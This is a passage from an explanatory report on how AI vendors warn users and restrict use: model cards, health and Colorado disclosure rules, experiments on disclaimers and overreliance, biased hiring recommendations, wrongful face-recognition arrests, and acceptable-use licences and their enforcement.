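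The interviewees liked being able to compare models quickly, and several thought the labels would help them talk to customers or managers. But some misread the measurements. One took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely hallucinates, a problem that image classifiers of this kind don't have. Others could not tell how the separate results produced the overall grade. The interviewees also paid more attention to energy use once they saw it on a label. Including an error-rate gap might also draw attention to fairness, though the researchers did not test this. The interviewees had volunteered because the idea interested them, and five were former colleagues of the researchers, so their generally favourable view is weak evidence of what other buyers would think.

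A vendor can provide the warnings in more than one length. The first page for the CV screener could contain the career-break warning, the untested conditions and the forbidden uses, with links to a table of results by group and to the full test report. Fischer and colleagues put a code on their labels that readers could scan for more information. The vendor should not reduce the first page to a letter grade, because a buyer cannot tell from it which applicants the tool treats badly.

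### Why the warnings are often weak

Vendors have little to gain from admitting faults. Suppose two companies sell similar screeners. One reports that its screener ranks women with career breaks lower, and the other has never checked. The honest vendor looks worse, although its product may be better. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards do not go through peer review, so nobody requires the second vendor to supply the missing information. Buyers can change this incentive by asking every bidder to complete the same table of error rates and treating a blank cell as worse than a moderate, disclosed gap.

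A model's risks also depend on what people do with it. The transcription program that invented words during pauses could embarrass a broadcaster, but the same fault in a doctor's notes could injure a patient. The developer can report how often the program invents words but may not know that a hospital uses it. Rao and colleagues therefore distinguish the risks of a model from those of a particular use, and find that most existing documentation covers only the model's risks. Whoever turns the model into a hiring or medical product needs to write a second card for that product.

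Warnings can also disappear when developers fine-tune, compress or merge published models, or use their output to train new ones. Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose these influences in a standard way, so a buyer may not know which earlier model's faults to look for. Even if the developer copies the original card, its fairness results may not apply to the new model, because fine-tuning can change a model's biases.

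The vendor of the CV screener should therefore name the language model and version it started from, and list which of that model's known limitations it has retested. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" with similar contents. The card would record which models influenced a new model, how the developer trained the new model to behave safely, and how it performed in realistic safety tests.

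### Letting AI draft the card

Language models can already write most of a card from a project's files, so lack of time is no longer a good excuse for skipping documentation. Toma and colleagues built a tool for this, MCGenie, and used it to write new cards for their 48 models. Other language models then checked each section against the source files. They classified 26 of the 48 cards as entirely correct and the other 22 as having one to three incorrect sections each. Most of the errors were mismatches with documents the card cited, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23% of the errors were guesses that the sources did not support.

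A second tool, MCTidy, only rearranges an existing model card under standard headings, yet the researchers had to correct 10% of the sections for invented or misread content. Most of these errors were in descriptive parts, such as intended users and ethical considerations, which are also the parts that should warn people. MCTidy ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model from early 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

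Even a better tool for writing model cards can't supply results from tests that nobody has run. MCGenie reduced the share of cards with no results for combined factors only slightly, from 92% to 85%. The share with no recommendations rose from 6% to 23%, though omitting recommendations may be better than inventing them. The tool also depended heavily on published research papers. Removing these changed its output far more than removing configuration files did.

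The other danger is that RiskRAG will produce more boilerplate, because it takes much of its material from the same 2,672 cards that developers have been copying, though it adapts the text to the new model. With the search settings that the researchers preferred, it found about 75% of the risks listed in good existing cards, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched one on the original card. Many of the others were probably real risks that the card had omitted. When the researchers read the results for ten popular models, they judged most of the additions relevant, and a later step removes some of the irrelevant ones. Even so, if a vendor published everything, readers could miss a serious fault found in testing because it appeared in a long list of general risks.

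The software can collect test results, fill in the technical details and suggest possible risks, but the vendor's staff should mark each risk as "tested", "seen in use" or "possible but untested", and delete those that don't apply. They should write "not tested" where they have no result, because software can easily fill the gap with a plausible paragraph that a reader could mistake for evidence.

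### Where the law requires documentation

US health regulators in effect require a model card, and they have specified its contents in unusual detail. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required companies that supply predictive tools with certified health-record software to let users, such as hospitals, see 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, the uses the vendor cautions against, how the vendor checked for fairness, the test results and the schedule for updates.

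In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the model-card requirements as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. If finalized as proposed, the change would end the federal requirements, so hospitals should check the current rule before relying on it. They can also copy the list of attributes into purchase contracts that would still bind the vendor after a repeal.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers many more kinds of decision, including those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The state's 2024 AI act never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed it on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189. 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026) explains that developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and appropriate use. The law applies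 when a system's output materially influences a decision, which it can do by ranking or scoring people, so the law could cover a CV screener.

The law also affects how a vendor wants to write its card. In a state discrimination case, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. A precise statement of intended use therefore protects the vendor, but the rule also gives the vendor a reason to exclude as many uses as possible, as the EU rules do. Because the vendor has to disclose only *known* limitations, it will have fewer to disclose if it avoids testing.

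Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended after xAI challenged the 2024 act in court. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed on 20 November that the compliance deadline was still 1 January 2027. Vendors would be unwise to count on a suspension, since the duties have a fixed starting date.

The attorney general's office held a hearing on the draft of the detailed rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final version would arrive too late for companies to prepare, and asked for a delay of at least 12 months. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Until 2030, a company will also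 have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so only the attorney general can enforce a vendor's duty to disclose the career-break problem in its documentation.

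## Warning people while they use a system

If the vendor of the CV screener also shows its career-break warning on the screen, recruiters will see it while choosing whom to interview. An on-screen warning is meant to reduce overreliance (accepting a system's output when it is wrong) without making people reject output that is right.

### The design of a warning

A vendor has four main choices to make about an on-screen warning:

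| Choice | Cheaper version | More demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | On every ranking | Only beside applications that show a career break |
| Where it appears | Below the ranking | Before the recruiter sees the ranking |
| What it says | "AI can make mistakes" | "This tool ranks qualified women with career breaks too low more often than other women" |
| What the recruiter must do | Nothing | Open the CV before rejecting the applicant |

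The simpler version of each takes an afternoon to write and install. The others need more work, and a warning triggered by risk also needs a way to detect the risk. Detection is easy when a gap in the dates on a CV reveals a career break. It is harder with a chatbot, because its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones. Required actions also take the customer's time. A recruiter who has to spend ten extra seconds on each of 400 applications loses more than an hour.

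The main weakness of a fixed warning is habituation. People who keep seeing the same message, usually for no good reason, stop noticing it. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong. If every answer carries a warning, 98% of the warnings accompany a correct answer, and users soon learn to ignore them. If the vendor's software instead flags only the 50 riskiest answers, and these include 12 of the 20 errors, then 24% of the warnings accompany an error instead of 2%, so they are worth reading. But the other eight errors appear with no warning, and users may take its absence as a sign that the answer is safe.

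### What happened in experiments

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three on-screen measures in an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each person attempted two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two photographed jars. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong.

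One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw red highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the result. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when their first answer had been different.

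| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio is how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean they couldn't tell the two apart, and those who saw plain advice scored only slightly higher.

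Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, which is a surprisingly good result for a single sentence. However, this was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of the ratio (*p* = 0.04), so it may be due to chance, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

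None of the three measures significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% after the advice. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between the advice and their own answer. They also became more confident after making the wrong choice than after making the right one.

Each person in the disclaimer group saw the sentence only four times, too few to show whether people would get used to it. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade with longer use and suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. They also note that answering first without help probably made people more careful than they would be at work.

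Other experiments give less support to general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for a task and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

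Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. In a study of three kinds of task, they helped people spot errors and rely on the system at the right times. Listing sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone could make people more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

A warning to check the output works better if checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would rely on an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. One click opened the documents behind each verdict in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information they had, whether the verdict was right or wrong. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the sources were links to other sites,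 and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. The vendor of the CV screener could put the relevant part of the CV next to the warning so that recruiters don't have to look for it.

A disclaimer may even increase trust, although the evidence for this is weak. In Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people thought it had influenced them. But this measure was poor, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one.

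### How a warning can lower accuracy

Some invented numbers show why it is not enough to make people more suspicious. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer 80% of the time and people working alone are right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right on the same question. Without a warning, they accept 90% of the AI's answers:

accuracy = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

A general warning then lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike to 70%:

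accuracy = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

With the warning, people reject 16 more of the AI's 80 right answers in every 100 decisions. They answer those questions themselves and get 40% of them wrong, which adds 6.4 mistakes. They also reject four more of the AI's 20 wrong answers and get 60% of those questions right, which avoids 2.4 mistakes. The warning has reduced overreliance, but it has caused four more mistakes than it prevented.

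Now suppose a more specific warning leaves people accepting 85% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. If *q* is the AI's accuracy, *h* the person's accuracy alone, and *a* and *b* the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, then

accuracy = *q*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*h*

With these numbers it comes to 82.4%. This is the only one of the three cases in which the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

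A warning that lowers *a* and *b* by the same amount improves accuracy only if *h* is greater than *q*, that is, if people are better at the task than the AI. Where the AI is better, the warning has to help people tell good output from bad to improve accuracy. A vendor that tests a warning should therefore measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because accuracy could fall even as overreliance falls.

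The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If following bad advice does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting good advice (6.4 ÷ 2.4), the general warning is worthwhile despite the lower accuracy. This could easily be true of an arrest, where following bad advice may put an innocent person in jail.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

Bias is harder to notice than a factual error because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) describe a University of Washington experiment on how people respond to biased recommendations. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two belonged to one other ethnic group, and the fifth was unqualified.

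Since participants had to choose three people, a careful participant would favour one group or the other. The researchers counted how often the majority was white. They also simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of bias, basing the moderate level on the behaviour of real language models. For highly paid jobs, the results were:

| AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
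|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed no significant preference without the AI, but they copied its bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted only slightly when it was severe. In a statement quoted by HR Dive, Wilson said people were "perfectly willing" to go along with the AI's biases if these were not obvious. This is a serious problem for vendors and regulators who rely on a human in the loop to catch discrimination.

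Some participants thought the recommendations were poor but still followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for highly paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no recommendations. They already had the doubts that a general warning is meant to raise, which suggests that telling them "this tool may be biased" would not have helped much.

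The closest thing to an on-screen warning about bias in the experiment was an implicit association test, which some participants took before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people associate ethnic groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

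Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, so professional recruiters might do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that human recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes than those made by AI alone. Results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. A warning that makes a recruiter stop and read may therefore be more useful than one that only mentions bias.

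The vendor of the CV screener could hide the rank of any application with a career break until the recruiter has read the CV and recorded an opinion. This could backfire by drawing attention to the break, which some recruiters may hold against the applicant. The vendor should first test it on a sample of applications and check whether qualified women with breaks get more interviews.

### Disappearing medical disclaimers

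While researchers were testing disclaimers, one common kind was disappearing from chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell every year:

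| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the fall could be because later years include other companies' models. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

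The early disclaimers did not always appear where patients most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of its answers about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Vendors have some reason to use fewer disclaimers. Among the models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), and a general warning reduces overall accuracy more as the AI improves. Repeating the warning in every answer also makes users more likely to ignore it. The researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may be more useful to a patient than "I am an AI". They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's web page.

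The argument against using language models for medical advice is that patients may mistake a fluent answer for professional advice, and that a model which is accurate on average can still be dangerously wrong about one person. Good test scores also don't guarantee that a model will help the people who use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual sources. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question.

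Adapting warnings to the question matters more than the number of disclaimers. If someone asks about chest pain, a useful warning lists the symptoms that require an ambulance. A question about how long a cold usually lasts probably needs no warning. Fewer answers would carry warnings, but people would still read them.

Vendors and deployers may also want disclaimers to limit their legal liability, but disclaimers may not protect them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

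### Cautions for judges

Courts have tried written warnings too. In Wisconsin, the report prepared for Eric Loomis's sentencing included high scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that relying on the scores was unfair because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge their scientific validity.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allowed judges to consider such scores but required every report containing them to carry written cautions:

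- The company treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs each factor.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
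- The company developed the software for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the ruling cited the news organisation's own investigation of COMPAS.

These cautions are far more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but a judge who reads that studies have raised questions about minority offenders still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Error rates for each group, measured on Wisconsin defendants, would have been more useful. Judges also see the same text in report after report, so they may stop paying attention to it.

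Loomis's report already cautioned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge mentioned Loomis's high risk anyway, although the Supreme Court accepted that the score had not determined the sentence. The court therefore required any judge who considers a score to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. An appeal court can review that explanation, whereas nobody can check whether a judge took a caution seriously.

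### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Warnings have failed most seriously in American policing. Face recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains that most or all of these faces belong to people other than the one in the photograph. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a result only as a lead and to find independent evidence before arresting anyone.

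The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether police looked for other evidence before arresting people identified by facial recognition software. Reporters found 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15, spread over 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

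Christopher Gatlin's case shows how little a warning can achieve. After two men attacked a security guard on a railway platform near St. Louis, a detective used software to search a database of mugshots for a match to a blurred image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. Under the city's policy, the results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The software's manual also required a high-quality image. Gatlin was one of several people the software returned, and nothing else connected him to the attack.

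Police then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered little. He discarded Gatlin's picture and pointed to another man. An officer encouraged him to imagine the men in a hat, and the guard changed his mind. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. The detective admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

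The officers could claim to have followed the policy, because they had looked for something besides the match. But a witness who chooses the same face has not supplied independent evidence, because the software picked someone who resembles the culprit and the witness may choose that person for the same resemblance. A better warning would state that a line-up does not count as confirmation and list things that do, such as an alibi check, location records, fingerprints or DNA.

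Good evidence does not help if officers ignore it. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer, and Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque. A warning about the software's accuracy would not have prevented this arrest, because officers did not ask whether the man in the video had committed a crime.

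The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and seven of the eight people arrested were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men. The newspaper's figures are limited evidence about warnings because the departments that shared records were not a random sample, and the records can't show how many officers a warning restrained. But they do show that a written policy often failed to prevent what it prohibited.

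By June 2026, the count of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had passed a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (Lyden and Peddie, 2026) describes the lawsuit of a Fort Myers man who was jailed after a false match. In September, a Tennessee woman sued over the six months she had spent in jail. She alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). In October, McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) described police in Florida making the same mistake.

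Nobody knows the true total. When the Post investigated, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose their use of facial recognition software. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* summarises an earlier Post investigation, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Defendants who don't know about the match can't point out that officers ignored a warning.

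Some courts and cities now attach consequences to ignoring a system's warning. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, Detroit agreed to require evidence independent of a face recognition match before officers ask for an arrest warrant. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's conclusion. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such lawsuits.

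The detective worked in Florence, where the Post had already found four arrests made without independent confirmation. According to the lawsuit, matches were only leads under the department's policy. Detroit's rule is stronger because a supervisor or judge can ask to see the evidence before the arrest. A software vendor has no comparable role in an arrest, and some vendors have stopped selling face recognition to the police rather than rely on a warning.

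## Restricting use through licences and contracts

A vendor that distrusts warnings but doesn't want to leave a market can require customers to accept limits on how they use its product. For example, the vendor of the fictional CV screener could contractually require recruiters to read each application before rejecting it, and cut off employers whose recruiters don't. How well this threat works depends mostly on whether the vendor can detect breaches and whether it still controls the software.

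### Agreements that can bind a customer

| Agreement | Used for | Whom it binds | What the vendor can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Systems that run on the vendor's computers | The account holder | Limit or close the account |
| Acceptable use policy | Hosted or downloaded systems | Anyone who accepts the terms or licence that includes it | Whatever those terms or that licence allow |
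| Behavioural-use licence | Models with published weights | Anyone who accepts the licence | Withdraw permission, or sue |
| Negotiated contract | Large companies and governments | The parties who signed | Whatever they agreed, such as an audit or a suspension |

An acceptable use policy is the vendor's list of forbidden or restricted uses. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that licences and terms of service generally don't refer to model cards, so a vendor that wants to forbid a use has to put it in the policy as well as the card.

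The best-known behavioural-use licences are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. They let people download a model but forbid listed uses. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, forbade using it to give medical advice.

Negotiated contracts can add or remove restrictions, and outsiders rarely see the terms. A regulator who reads only a vendor's public policy may therefore not know what the vendor allows its largest customers to do. Vendors also change their public policies to suit customers. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

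### Wording that can be enforced

Most clauses forbid a kind of conduct without defining it. The examples below on surveillance, high-stakes decisions and weapons come from 2024 and early 2025 policies quoted by Klyman and by Henderson and Lemley (2025) in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

| Subject | Typical wording | What a customer could dispute |
|---|---|---|
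| Discrimination | No discrimination against a protected class | Is a selection-rate ratio of 0.78 discrimination or chance? |
| Surveillance | No "tracking or monitoring people without their consent" (Google) | Does a line in an employment contract count as consent? |
| High-stakes decisions | No harmful automated decisions "without human supervision in high-risk domains" such as employment (Google) | Does a recruiter who approves 400 rejections with one click supervise them? |
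| Weapons | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons" (OpenAI) | Does translating intercepted messages for a targeting team count? |

A vendor that wants to prove a breach needs a clause that refers to something it can check. The CV screener's contract could state:

> The customer will not reject an applicant until a recruiter has opened that person's application. The software records each time a recruiter opens an application, and the vendor may inspect the record on ten days' notice.

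If the record shows that recruiters opened 30 of the 400 applications they rejected, nobody needs to argue about what "supervision" means. An employer can still comply with this clause without reviewing applications properly, since a recruiter could open all 400 in 20 minutes, spending three seconds on each. But the vendor would at least know which customer to question.

### What developers forbid

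Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each explicitly banned in 26 policies. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only eight policies restricted medical advice, and weapons and surveillance were each mentioned in seven. All 30 policies banned illegal content, so the nine that didn't mention discrimination may still have prohibited some unlawful forms of it.

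Anthropic's policy had the most restrictions (69), while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had only six in its policy. Developers that published their weights averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for those that didn't, so longer lists don't appear to mean stricter control. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer has little to lose by banning a use if it has no way to enforce the ban.

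These counts are a baseline, because developers keep rewriting their policies. Meta, for example, dropped a ban on using Llama's output to improve other companies' language models when it released Llama 3.1. Microsoft was not in the survey, but its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes its current terms as prohibiting uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians and requiring customers to have human oversight and access controls.

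The differences between policies create a problem for companies that resell other developers' models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Anthropic and Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy differed from each of the others on more than 50 of the 127 restrictions. Amazon would have to enforce several sets of rules or apply the strictest rule on every subject to every model. Klyman found little evidence that resellers did either.

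Restrictions are much less common among published models as a whole. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% (about 79,000) had a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% (about 400,000) had an open-source licence, which allows any use. The count gives a little-used model the same weight as Llama, so it shows which licences developers choose, not how much AI use the restrictions cover.

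McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, but an earlier study they cite put the share of restricted models above 20% after 18 months of growth from mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, that share has fallen, even if the number of restricted models has risen. Some developers have also changed their minds. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

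### Detecting breaches and closing accounts

A vendor enforcing its terms usually starts by detecting a possible breach, then warns the customer, then suspends or closes the account. In theory, it can then sue. The law rarely requires vendors to enforce their terms. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's rules for generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, through warnings, limits or suspension.

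With a hosted system, every request passes through computers that the vendor or its cloud partner controls, so the vendor can cancel a customer's access immediately. OpenAI did this, without needing a judge's permission, to a developer whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips in conversations with voters.

Anthropic publishes some of its enforcement figures every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition lists 1.45 million for the second half, and the July 2026 edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals, equal to 3.5% of the bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals.

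An eightfold rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection, more customers, or the same people opening new accounts after each ban. The totals also combine bans for different offences, since Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported countries as well as those that repeatedly breach its usage policy. They don't show whether the company has ever closed an account because of biased hiring.

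Vendors can detect some breaches of their use restrictions more easily than others. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, and 84% came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images. Vendors can't detect discrimination this way. A request to rank five CVs looks the same whether or not the employer uses the answer fairly, and the bias may appear only after thousands of rankings.

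Vendors do not always try to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley report that several developers' terms forbade unsupervised professional advice while their models readily answered medical, legal and financial questions. Strict enforcement can also hinder safety testing, because researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour may have to break the rules. In a study that Klyman cites, none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for such researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users who infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The company removed the sentence after researchers complained that it discouraged legitimate testing.

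### Copies the vendor cannot recall

A vendor that has published a model's weights cannot disable a customer's copy when it withdraws the licence. The vendor also may not learn of a breach. McDuff and colleagues, who promote behavioural-use licences and built a tool for writing them, concede that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Existing scanners may reveal that a product contains particular code, but not how people use the product. Watermarks and other methods of tracing a model may eventually help, but proof that an employer runs a particular model would not show that it rejects women unfairly.

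Under US law, a vendor that finds a breach may have no good legal claim, as Henderson and Lemley explain. A copyright licence is permission to copy. If the user breaks its conditions, the permission can end, and the owner can sue over further copying. The owner can also sue people who never accepted the licence, because copyright applies to everyone. But the vendor can do this only if it has a copyright in the model, and a model's weights are numbers that a training program produces. Henderson and Lemley think courts may well regard them as purely functional, in which case the vendor has no copyright to enforce.

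The vendor would then have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose a company accepts the licence for a CV-ranking model and reposts the file without the licence. An employer that downloads the reposted copy has promised the vendor nothing. The vendor might sue the company that reposted the file, but would struggle to prove how much money it had lost.

Federal copyright law can also override contract claims that are essentially copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley expect this to be a bigger problem for clauses that forbid building a competing model than for clauses against deception or impersonation, which protect people from something other than copying. Courts disagree about which contract claims copyright law overrides. American anti-hacking law is unlikely to help vendors enforce their restrictions, because the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that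 people with lawful access to a computer don't violate that law merely by breaking the rules for using it.

By early 2025, according to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Many developers have a reason not to sue, because they trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbid automated copying. A ruling that upheld a developer's own terms could help those websites enforce theirs against it.

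Supporters of these licences reply that a licence can work without a lawsuit. Klyman expects most companies to comply because their lawyers avoid risk, and most individuals because they do not want to do what the licence forbids. He also suggests that developers who want many business customers may leave out restrictions for fear that cautious lawyers will recommend a different model, which would mean that lawyers do read the terms. Both points are plausible, though neither is based on measured compliance. They matter more for fairness than for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster will ignore the licence, while biased hiring happens mostly at ordinary companies with personnel departments and something to lose.

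Open-source developers object to restricting use at all. Free software rests on four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it, and to share modified versions. A licence that forbids some purposes breaks the first freedom, however worthy the restrictions. Two practical objections are that the developer alone decides which uses are acceptable, and that someone who combines several models may have to obey incompatible restrictions. A licence can also protect the vendor's business as well as the public. The licence for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, for example, forbids using the model or its output to build a competing foundation model.

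Henderson and Lemley accept that weak licences leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful misuse, but they would rather legislators decide which uses to forbid. Their position is convincing for discrimination in hiring, which is already illegal, so a licence can do little more than repeat the ban. A licence is more useful where no law covers a use, or where the vendor knows of a specific weakness, such as the CV screener's poor ranking of women with career breaks.

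### What Microsoft could see

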